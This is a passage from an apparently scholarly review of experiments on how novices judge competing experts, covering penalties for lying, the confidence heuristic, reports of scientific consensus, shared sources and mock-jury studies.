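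The participants were 324 adults taking undergraduate classes at a large public university. They had 60 seconds for each problem and gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. Guessing therefore earned nothing on average. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants at random before each problem to be the experts, showed them the correct answer, and had each tell the rest "a" or "b". One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered incorrectly. The other's pay was the reverse. Everyone knew that the experts had opposite interests, but the listeners did not know which expert earned money when they answered correctly.

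In theory, listeners should ignore both experts. If one says "a" and the other says "b", nothing shows which to believe. If both say "a", the friendly expert may be lying for some reason, or the hostile one may be telling the truth. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore added conditions that might make the statements more useful:

- a penalty of $1, $5 or $15 for any expert who lied;
- a 50% or 100% chance that the experimenters would check the statements and silently replace any false ones, in some versions with a $1 or $2 penalty for an expert caught lying;
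- up to three rounds in which the experts could give reasons and reply to each other, after which the listeners read a transcript.

The $15 penalty made lying irrational. With the usual 11 listeners, the hostile expert's earnings would be:

| Hostile expert's choice | All 11 listeners answer correctly | All 11 answer incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | −$5.50 | +$5.50 |
| Lies | −$20.50 | −$9.50 |

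Each expert's worst payoff from telling the truth was higher than their best payoff from lying. The experimenters quizzed the listeners on these payoffs and corrected any mistakes, so a listener who could not do the math still had good reason to believe both experts.

A $1 penalty should deter lying much less. The hostile expert earns $1 for each listener he turns from a right answer to a wrong one, so he gains by lying if he expects to mislead two or more. But in *Nothing But the Truth?*, a companion paper on the same experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that the $1, $5 and $15 penalties raised the chance of a truthful statement by 41, 45 and 44 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. Perhaps announcing any penalty made lying seem like breaking a rule, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

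### Easy and difficult problems

The next table shows estimated earnings in cents per problem. The estimates adjust for differences between the groups, which is why one exceeds the 50-cent maximum a listener could earn. A problem counts as difficult if fewer than half of the control group solved it.

| Condition | Below-median math scorers | Above-median math scorers | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
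|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $2 penalty | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |

Competing experts did not help the weaker math students, who earned 7 cents with them and 9 cents alone. When the experts exchanged reasons, the weaker students' earnings rose to 27 cents. The estimated gap between weaker and stronger students was still 7 cents, the same as when students worked alone. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap, because the difference was not statistically significant. But the estimate was less precise than before, so it is safer to say that reasons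 helped both groups. There is better evidence that the $15 penalty closed the gap, since it reduced the estimate to 1 cent.

Reasons helped much less when the problems were difficult. On easy problems, listeners earned 45 cents with reasons and 25 cents with bare statements. On difficult problems, they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without them. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments about difficult problems were too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying. When experts paid $1 each time they gave a reason, listeners earned almost the same amounts, 41 cents on easy problems and 12 cents on difficult ones.

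The comparison on difficult problems may slightly understate how much reasons helped. With bare statements, the hostile expert sometimes told the truth, so the two experts agreed. Listeners generally believed the experts when they agreed, and were nearly always right, because both experts lied together only twice. This agreement accounts for most of the benefit of competition without reasons. Listeners who did not hear two true statements earned no more than people working alone. When the experts gave reasons, the hostile one always lied, so listeners never had an agreement to rely on. Reasons may therefore have helped a little on difficult problems, while listeners lost the help they had received from agreement. Listeners who heard reasons still earned far less than the 36 cents listeners earned with a $1 penalty.

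Penalties and most forms of checking made experts' statements more reliable. They helped on both kinds of problem because listeners needed to know only that the statements were more reliable and did not have to understand the math. They did not make anyone better at telling true statements from false ones. Under a $15 penalty, nearly every statement is true, so a listener who believes everything will do very well.

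### The exception and the limits

The main exception was a 50% chance of a check with no penalty. Listeners in this condition lost an average of 9 cents on difficult problems, which is worse than guessing. A check without a penalty gives the hostile expert little reason to be honest, and experts were not significantly more truthful than under competition alone. But this does not explain why listeners did worse than people working alone. Half the time they should have heard the correct answer twice, and believing it would have earned them money. Each condition used only some of the control group's 24 problems, so a few unusual ones may have distorted the estimate. Adding a $2 penalty raised earnings on difficult problems to only 14 cents, while a $1 penalty raised them to 43. A larger penalty should help at least as much as a smaller one, so the estimates for individual conditions are probably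 quite noisy.

Some listeners also failed to use good information. When the experimenters checked every statement, copying the experts would have earned a listener 50 cents per problem, but weaker students averaged 26 cents and stronger students 32. In informal conversations afterward, Boudreau and McCubbins learned that participants who behaved oddly in this condition had been bored, made mistakes or wanted to see what would happen. They cite an earlier experiment that paid people for predicting "heads" however the coin landed, yet only 86% of their predictions were "heads". Some of the errors in any such study are therefore unrelated to how people judge experts.

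Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that courts could improve decisions by strengthening their existing safeguards, without replacing ordinary jurors with experts. They liken the penalties to perjury charges and the checks to cross-examination. The second comparison seems weak because a cross-examining lawyer cannot replace a false statement with a true one, and the jury still has to decide whether the lawyer or the witness is right. Cross-examination is more like the exchange of reasons, which helped least on difficult problems.

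Penalties are also harder to apply in court. The experimenters had an answer key, so they could identify every lie, but nobody has one for the cause of Joiner's cancer. The experts in the laboratory also knew the answer for certain, so any false statement was deliberate. A perjury penalty would not stop a toxicologist from testifying to a wrong theory she sincerely believes. Penalties and checks can replace the novice's understanding only where someone else can find out what is true. The same limit applies to debate between AI systems if the systems know more than anyone who could check them.

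The listeners also differed from typical novices. Even the "below-median" group included people who had scored better than 87% of test takers. A student who cannot solve a math problem in 60 seconds may still recognize a good solution, while a juror would usually find it harder to recognize a good argument in toxicology.

In other ways, the listeners had less to go on than a juror does. Each problem had new experts, so no expert could build a track record. The experts sat behind partitions, and in some sessions an experimenter read their statements aloud to hide their voices. Listeners therefore could not judge them by credentials or by how confident they seemed.

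## Experiments on advisor confidence as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists have also run experiments in which a speaker's confidence is the main evidence listeners have for judging what the speaker says. They call treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the "confidence heuristic". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works but can fail.

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the heuristic with two friends choosing between restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound surer, and Ben should go along with her even if she doesn't explain why. This works because the friends want the same outcome, so Ava has no reason to fake confidence, and because her confidence comes from better information. Either condition can fail. A used-car dealer who is certain that a car will last five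 more years doesn't share the buyer's interests, while a sincere crank may share his listener's interests but be confident without knowledge. An expert called by one party in court can have interests that differ from the judge's, or can be confident without knowledge.

### Why an overconfident advisor can look better

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisors. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. But the "extreme" advisor was more confident than the "moderate" one, giving a stock an 80% chance of rising when the moderate advisor gave it 65%. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, so the extra 15 points were overconfidence.

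In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme advisor. Wake Forest University's press release about the early results, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that two thirds would rather hire him. Students also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence raised their estimates of how many forecasts he had got right.

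A made-up example shows why this happens. Advisor A always says he is 95% sure and is right 70% of the time. Advisor B always says she is 75% sure and is right 75% of the time. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the advisor was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

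- Advisor A: 0.70 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27
- Advisor B: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.19

Someone who knew nothing and said "50%" every time would score 0.25. A's answers are right more often than guesses would be, but his probabilities score worse than that baseline.

A novice without feedback sees only the advisors' stated confidence, 95% for A and 75% for B. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question and she accepts both figures, she will give A's answer odds of 19 to 3, or a probability of 86%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the true probability is only 44%, and she should side with B.

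Feedback may not help the novice if she scores the advisors one claim at a time. Whenever A is right, his 95% is closer to the outcome than B's 75%, so A looks like the better forecaster on 70% of the claims. Sah and colleagues suggest that something similar may have misled Price and Stone's students. The novice would do better to count A's mistakes. An advisor who was right 95% of the time would make three or more mistakes in ten claims only about 1% of the time, and A averages three in ten. To show that B is right more often than A, she would typically need more than a thousand claims from each.

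### Pairs with a shared goal

Price and Stone's students had no real stake in the stocks and never spoke to the advisors. Pulford and colleagues instead had pairs of participants talk to each other and paid them based on their joint decisions. In the first experiment, each pair looked at the same nine photographs and tried to identify a suspect. One partner had a police-style composite that closely resembled one of the faces, and the other had a composite that resembled none of them. They could talk but could not show each other their composites. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face and nothing if they disagreed. The partners swapped roles from trial to trial, and neither knew who had the better evidence.

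The other two experiments used an easier task, in which pairs decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One partner saw a target that nearly matched one of the shapes, while the other partner's target was halfway between them in size. In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others used instant messages.

| Experiment | Participants | Both chose the answer favored by the strong evidence | Both chose another answer | Disagreed |
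|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: faces | 56 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| 2: shapes | 82 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 3: shapes, in person or by message | 78 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

The face experiment provides the clearest evidence of persuasion. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a poor composite chose the target face only 7% of the time. After talking to a partner with a good composite, people with a poor one chose it 60% of the time. The shape results are less dramatic than they look, because someone with weak evidence had an even chance of guessing right. Judging by the second experiment's pilot study, two people who never spoke would both have chosen the target shape about 48% of the time.

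Participants were 11 to 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they had strong evidence. But the experimenters varied the evidence and did not vary confidence directly, so the results do not prove that confidence persuaded their partners. Partners discussing faces could also describe ears and hairstyles. Those comparing shapes had less to describe, and their whole conversation might be one person suggesting "A" and the other agreeing. In the third experiment, the partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and people who suggested answers first more often were more persuasive. Instant messages worked about as well as talking face to face, so listeners did not need to hear a confident voice.

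The confidence heuristic sometimes failed. People with a good composite chose the target face 73% of the time alone but only 66% after talking to a worse-informed partner. They seemed less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence was under about 25 points, though Pulford and colleagues call this only a possible trend. In the third experiment, dominant people and those who scored low on openness were more persuasive when their evidence was weak.

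### When errors show

Some psychologists argue that listeners assume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they have a chance to check, and then punish the speaker if the confidence was unjustified. This is known as the calibration hypothesis.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested how confidence and errors affect a witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007) describes its two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a transcript about a campus theft. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted some doubt, but if the witness had put the thief's departure an hour and a half too early, they found the confident one less credible. In the second, 103 participants compared two witnesses who disagreed about a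 car accident. They first favored the confident witness, but switched after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) again asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on how well each witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

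The errors in the 2007 experiments were easy to spot, as when a witness gets a time wrong, but a juror may never discover that a toxicologist has misread a study. Sah and colleagues therefore varied how easily people could find out whether an advisor was right.

Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win $100 for accuracy. After each guess, an advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was. Participants could then revise their guess. Confident advisors said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisors named the right range for five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four ranges every time.

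In the first study, all 184 participants saw the correct weight after each of those five photographs. They rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisors at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Confident, inaccurate advisors got 2.2, less than the 2.8 for inaccurate advisors who had sounded unsure. Participants moved 84% of the way from their first guess toward an accurate advisor's estimate. They moved 54% of the way toward an inaccurate advisor's, even though that advisor had been wrong all five times. The advisor's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

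The second study gave 377 people free feedback, no feedback or the option to buy it.

| Feedback on the advisor | Movement toward confident advisors | Movement toward unconfident advisors | Effect of the advisor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | Large: 82% if accurate, 53% if not |
| None | 93% | 60% | None: 77% if accurate, 79% if not |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Not significant |

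The two studies' results differ because feedback gave participants a better basis than confidence for judging advisors. With free feedback, the second study's results largely matched the first's. Without it, participants could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, so they followed the confident ones. They rated confident advisors only slightly more credible than unconfident ones (3.5 against 3.2), but shifted their own judgments much further toward the confident advisors' advice.

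When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once. It cost one lottery ticket per photograph, half the maximum they could earn on that photograph, so many may have reasonably decided that it was not worth the price. But participants with a confident advisor were less likely to buy feedback (35%) than those with an unconfident one (53%). Participants who never bought feedback moved their answers 83% of the way toward a confident advisor's and 42% of the way toward an unconfident advisor's. Among buyers, the advisor's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, so feedback may not fully explain why they differed from non-buyers.

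Price and Stone's students also learned how the stocks had performed, but still preferred the overconfident advisor. Sah and colleagues point out that the students apparently earned nothing for judging well and did not have to make their own forecasts, so they may have paid less attention. The extra 15 points of confidence may also have been too small to notice, whereas an advisor who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row is easy to notice.

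### Competition between advisors

If customers choose an advisor who says "95%", other advisors have a reason to say it too. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisors sold their advice. Advisors were overconfident even when each had a customer to themselves, and overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers, including in a study where some advisors were better than others. Competition can therefore make confidence useless as a sign of knowledge, and the same can happen in court when parties look for witnesses who sound certain.

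Radzevick and Moore blame customers for rewarding confidence and doing too little to penalize mistakes. If they are right, advisors should become more careful once customers start penalizing overconfidence. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this in four experiments and a survey of professional advisors. Advisors expressed more overconfidence than people who made judgments in private, even after the recipients of their advice had punished them for it. They exaggerated deliberately when others would be assessing their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent, not because they had deceived themselves or were trying to be helpful. Better-informed listeners can still protect themselves by ignoring such advisors, but the advisors are unlikely to become more honest.

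### When less certainty is more persuasive

An advisor can sound confident and still admit that the future is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested the effects of each separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants thought less of advisors who began a baseball forecast with "I am not sure, but I think". They rated advisors who gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning, or gave a range of likely scores, at least as highly as advisors who simply predicted a win. When asked to choose between these last two kinds of advisor, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. However, participants disliked hearing "probably" from advisors who otherwise seemed confident.

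Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, tested whether people follow advice that comes with a range. In one study, participants predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess of 45. Some also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people were at least somewhat more likely to follow advice with a range in 11, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good, so a range can make people trust an advisor more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

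Experts probably shouldn't count on gaining influence by sounding unsure, though the evidence is mixed. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that experts are more persuasive when they sound uncertain, perhaps because listeners don't expect it. In a later replication of their restaurant-review experiment, experts were instead more persuasive when they sounded certain, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The replication, which had 1,018 participants and followed a plan that a journal had reviewed in advance, is better evidence than the original.

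People also differ in how they interpret an advisor's confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation allowed certainty. Price and Stone had found hints of the reverse, in that students who enjoyed thinking hard preferred the extreme advisor. The two results may be compatible, since people can enjoy thinking hard without being good at catching their own mistakes.

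Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. Such variation is a sensible cue, because an advisor who always says "95%" gives no hint about which forecasts to doubt, but advisors can fake variation as easily as they can fake confidence.

Expert witnesses may also be most credible when they are moderately confident. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, randomly assigned participants to watch one of three films of an expert testifying with low, moderate or high confidence. The participants, 300 undergraduates according to Florida Tech's *Expert Witness & Credibility*, found the moderately confident witness the most credible. Psychiatric News contrasts this with another study, in which lawyers and judges preferred highly confident experts. Lawyers who choose witnesses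 by their own preference may therefore pick people who are too confident to impress a jury. But each level of confidence had only one film, so the result may partly reflect how the actor played the part. The experiment also could not show whether moderately confident experts are more likely to be right, since it measured only whether participants believed the witness.

### How closely confidence tracks accuracy

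Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, describe the link between advisors' confidence and their accuracy as "weak to nonexistent". Sah and colleagues are less pessimistic, citing studies in which the two are often positively correlated, though sometimes only weakly, and others in which they are unrelated.

Confidence may track knowledge well enough to help a listener choose between two people, but too loosely to show how far to trust either. In the pilot study for Pulford and colleagues' second experiment, people with strong evidence chose the target shape 90% of the time and were about 86% confident on average. People with weak evidence were right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss, but were still about 74% confident. A listener would usually have done well by following the more confident person, but would have overestimated how often people with weak evidence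 were right by taking the 74% literally.

People are often badly overconfident even when they are trying to be honest. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges typically contain it only 30% to 60% of the time. Practice with quick feedback can probably correct much of this. Murphy and Winkler found in 1977 that when US National Weather Service forecasters gave a probability of rain, it rained about that often. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but doctors may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

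The timing of a speaker's confidence also matters. According to Wixted and Wells (2017), eyewitnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate if the police test them properly, while unsure witnesses often make mistakes. Confidence at trial is a poorer guide, because repeated questioning can raise it without adding evidence. Yet jurors may rely on it most. In *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, 1,684 Americans watched videos of mock trials and gave the most weight to how confident the eyewitness was in court, whether or not the witness had been confident at the police lineup.

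## Experiments on expert agreement and disagreement

A confident expert may be alone in her opinion, so a novice also has reason to ask how many other experts share it. Psychologists have tested whether people change their minds when they learn that experts agree, whether they notice when agreeing sources all rely on one person, and how they judge experts who disagree.

### Reports of a scientific consensus

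In a typical experiment, some participants read that nearly all scientists accept a claim, such as that people are causing climate change. Researchers then ask all participants how many scientists accept the claim and whether they accept it themselves. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccination. Reading one message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but belief in the claim by only 0.12. Someone who had read a message would give a higher estimate of agreement than someone who had not about 65% of the time, and would hold the stronger belief about 53% of the time. If the messages had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

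Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, found similar results among 10,527 people. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening raised estimates of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief that the climate is changing by 0.06, and belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10. Support for public action rose by 0.02, too little to distinguish from no change. The samples did not represent whole countries, since 68% of participants had a university degree and Lebanon contributed only nine people.

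Belief may have moved so little partly because participants had already estimated scientific agreement at 85% on average, so they learned little from the message. People can also learn what scientists think without being persuaded. Some may answer "97%" only because they remember the figure or suspect the researchers want that answer. But *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a reanalysis of the 27-country data and a large US dataset, found evidence that participants had really corrected their estimates.

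Supporters of the "gateway belief model" expect small changes in belief and worry to lead to more support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that consensus messages do increase support. But an effect that works through such small changes will be hard to detect in a single study. According to Newswise, van Stekelenburg and other researchers also tried explaining what a scientific consensus is before reporting one. This changed misconceptions about the safety of GM food but worked less well for climate change.

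In these experiments, people trusted a claim slightly more when they heard that scientists agreed on it. But the messages reported a real consensus on claims that the evidence supports, so the experiments cannot show whether people would resist a consensus that was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### When agreeing sources share one origin

By Goldman's reasoning, four people who repeat one expert's opinion add no support to it unless they had some way of telling whether the expert was right. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people discount such repetition. One group read four news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert. A second group read four articles that made the same prediction but all cited the same expert, and a third read only one article with that prediction. Everyone also read an article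 that predicted the opposite. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

Four articles citing one expert were almost as convincing as four articles citing four experts. The table shows how many points each set of four added, compared with reading one article on each side. Each experiment had 240 participants.

| What participants read | Four articles, four original sources | Four articles, one original source |
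|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles on Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles on a bear at a high school | +23 | +4 |

Participants could usually pick out the sources' names from a list, so inattention does not explain the results. In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of agreement they would find more believable, and half chose articles with separate sources. When these people then read the articles, four separate experts raised their ratings by 20 points and one repeated expert by 14. The six-point gap was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed some discounting.

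In the bear case, unlike in the other cases, readers gave little extra weight to four articles that all relied on one student's sighting. A student can know about a bear by seeing it, so four students who each saw one are clearly better evidence than one student. It is much less clear that four economists are better than one, because they may all have used the same official statistics, just as several AI models may have learned from the same text. Participants may therefore have given too little weight to the four economists, as well as too much to the one who was cited repeatedly.

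Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this explanation in experiments described in UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022). When they told participants that the experts had used different data and methods, four experts became more convincing than one repeated expert. They then showed 200 people social media posts about polls for a fictional election. Participants were more convinced when the posts cited several independent pollsters than when every post cited the same one. A further study with 365 people had the same result.

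Participants still gave some weight to repetition. This could be a mistake, since familiar claims tend to feel truer. But the researchers point out that people may assume news outlets all cite one expert because she is the best qualified. This reasoning would be a version of Coady's argument that a follower's choice of whom to copy can be evidence, and it is reasonable if the outlets can identify well-qualified experts.

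*Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Perfors and Ransom, 2022) suggests that people also need to see that the sources shaped the opinions. In two experiments, participants read four posts that shared news reports about studies, and it made no difference whether the reports were all the same or all different. In a third, the people posting said they had formed their opinions after reading the studies. Separate studies were then more persuasive than a repeated one when they supported a claim, but less persuasive when they opposed it. This is weak evidence, because nobody predicted that reversal and a statistical model that accounted for independence fit the data only marginally better than one that ignored it.

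### Conflicting results

Mercier and Miton (2019) found that people were more sensitive to whether opinions had shared origins. In one scenario, three friends say that a restaurant isn't great. Participants gave these opinions less weight if the friends added that Peter had told them it was disappointing. They also discounted a majority whose members had all seen the same event or had the same motive, but not one whose members had similar ways of thinking.

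Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Social influence and informational independence*, point out that the friends in the restaurant scenario who don't mention Peter have presumably eaten there, so participants may have been discounting hearsay in general, whether or not it all came from one person. In their own experiment, 200 people predicted the results of fictional mayoral elections after seeing the opinions of five cartoon townspeople who had watched the news. Participants moved just as far toward the townspeople's opinions when four of the five had watched the same channel as when only two had. This was a subtle test, because people who watch the same news can still reach their own conclusions.

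Most of these studies used only four or five agreeing sources. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, showed people up to ten posts in favor of GM crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, posts citing new experts kept raising confidence, while more posts citing the same expert did not. The result was similar when the posts opposed GM crops. However, the researchers excluded participants in the repeated-expert group who remembered seeing more than two experts, and those are the people most likely to mistake repetition for agreement.

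Averages also hide large differences between people. In Alister and colleagues' *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 Americans each judged 60 claims. Almost all moved toward the consensus, but Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% were consistently more persuaded by independent sources.

The experiments suggest that most people can see why it matters whether sources are independent, but often don't take it into account unless someone makes the connection between the sources obvious. Similarly, in six experiments with 1,197 people, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier's *How wise is the crowd* found that participants thought informants who agreed were more accurate and more competent, but less so when they knew the informants were systematically biased. A juror who hears two witnesses agree may never learn that both relied on the same study, and a lawyer who called them both has no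 reason to tell her.

### One expert on each side

Journalists and courts often present one expert for each side of a question, regardless of how many experts hold each view. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested whether this misleads people even when they know how the experts are divided. All participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of several issues. Some also read conflicting comments from two of the experts.

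People who read the comments thought the experts agreed less overall. They also distinguished less clearly between issues on which nearly all the experts agreed and issues that divided them. On the issues with a strong consensus, they were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. This happened even though the comments contained no information about how many experts held each view, and the readers could see the full count. Jurors usually hear only two experts, so a one-against-one presentation may mislead them more.

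People also have to decide why experts disagree. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to explain disputes over 56 forecasts from seven fields. Those with less education, or who said they knew little about a topic, were most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to blame bias from money or ideology. The most educated, and those who did best on tests of reasoning, were most likely to say that the subject was complex or partly random. Any of these explanations can be right, but the survey suggests that people's choice of explanation depends partly on their own characteristics as well as on the dispute.

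### Who counts as an expert

Political and cultural values can affect whom people accept as an expert. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed American adults a fictional scientist with a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They randomly varied whether he described climate change as a serious, established risk or said that the evidence was not yet clear. When he called it a serious risk, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When he said that the evidence was unclear, the second group was more likely than the first to accept him as an expert. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste and gun laws.

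Someone who judges experts this way tends to count those who agree with her and forget the rest, and may sincerely believe that most experts share her view. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to "cultural cognition", a tendency to form beliefs that fit the values of one's group.

The main reply is that people could show the same pattern while trying only to be accurate. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for politically motivated reasoning about climate change cannot rule this out. A prior opinion can produce the pattern without loyalty to any group. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a claim is false, and thinks an unfamiliar scientist is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). If he says that the claim is true, she should lower her estimate of the chance that he is good from 50% to 26%,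 because good scientists seldom say things that are probably false. If he says that it is false, she should raise her estimate to 62%.

If this reply is right, she should still learn something from the scientist, raising her probability that the claim is true from 10% to 21% even though she now thinks less of him. Someone protecting an identity might not change it, or might lower it. Većkalov and colleagues' results fit the more hopeful account, because consensus messages did not backfire among right-leaning people or those who distrusted climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, mainly because they had started with lower ones. But among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left were likely to raise it more than those on the right. These results also concern what people think scientists believe, which may be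 easier to change than what they believe themselves.

Kahan has questioned whether the effects of consensus messages in the laboratory would last outside it, where people hear competing messages and have identities to defend. A similar doubt applies to most of the experiments on agreement, which were short online studies of questions that participants had little personal reason to care about. People might notice shared sources more often in real decisions. A patient choosing between two operations might ask each surgeon where the advice came from, and jurors can point out to each other that two witnesses relied on the same study. But higher stakes could also make people judge worse, if fear or loyalty makes them want a particular answer. The online studies cannot show which effect would be larger. Many of them also used claims with no known answer, such as the forecast for Japan's economy,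 so they cannot show how often overlooking a shared source leads to a wrong decision.

### Agreement with one's own opinion

A novice with an opinion of her own can also judge advisors by how often they agree with it. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied this in nine experiments with 360 participants, using questions with known answers. Participants dated historical events or judged which of two boxes contained more dots. They answered, saw a computer-generated advisor's advice, and answered again. After trying two advisors, they could choose which one to consult. Only some participants learned whether their answers were right while trying the advisors.

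| Share of choices that went to | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more accurate advisor, over a less accurate one | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| The advisor who agreed more, over one who agreed less | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| An accurate advisor, over one who tended to agree | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures between 45% and 54% do not differ significantly from an even split. Without feedback, participants preferred advisors who agreed with them more often. On average, they did not prefer agreement to accuracy, although Jaquiery and Yeung had expected them to. Some always chose the accurate advisor, and others always chose the one who agreed with them more often. With feedback, most chose the accurate advisor.

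Agreement is a reasonable cue to an advisor's accuracy if the novice is right more often than not and the advisor answers independently. Participants were right about the dots 71% of the time. An advisor who was right 80% of the time would agree with them on 63% of trials (0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20), and one who was right 60% of the time would agree on 54%. A participant could therefore identify the more accurate advisor without seeing any correct answers. The difference is small, though, which may be why people noticed it after 60 trials with each advisor in the dots task but not after 15 in the dates task.

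Agreement favors the less accurate advisor when the novice is usually wrong, as she may be about a common misconception. If she is right only 40% of the time, the advisor who is right 80% of the time agrees with her on 44% of questions, and the one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 48%, so she would do better to choose the one who disagrees with her more. Agreement is also misleading if the advisor shares her biases, and it is uninformative if he learns her answer before giving his own and repeats it.

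## Mock-jury experiments on credentials, complexity and weak science

Jurors hear the evidence behind an expert's opinion, as well as how confident the expert is and how many colleagues agree. Psychologists have staged trials to test how much that evidence influences them. In a typical experiment, mock jurors read or watch a short trial and give a verdict. The researchers change one detail between versions, such as the expert's credentials or the quality of a study, and compare the responses.

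### Two routes to persuasion

Many of these experiments draw on a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, which holds that a message can persuade people by a central or a peripheral route. People on the central route examine the content, so strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. People on the peripheral route rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. The central route takes more effort, so people follow it only if they are motivated and able to. In some versions of the theory, people can use both routes at once.

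In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the role of motivation with a message in favor of compulsory exams for final-year students. Some participants thought a national education commission had prepared it, and others thought a high-school class had. Participants with little personal stake in the exams found the message much more persuasive when they thought it came from the commission. Those with a personal stake responded to the quality of the arguments, and the supposed author made no difference.

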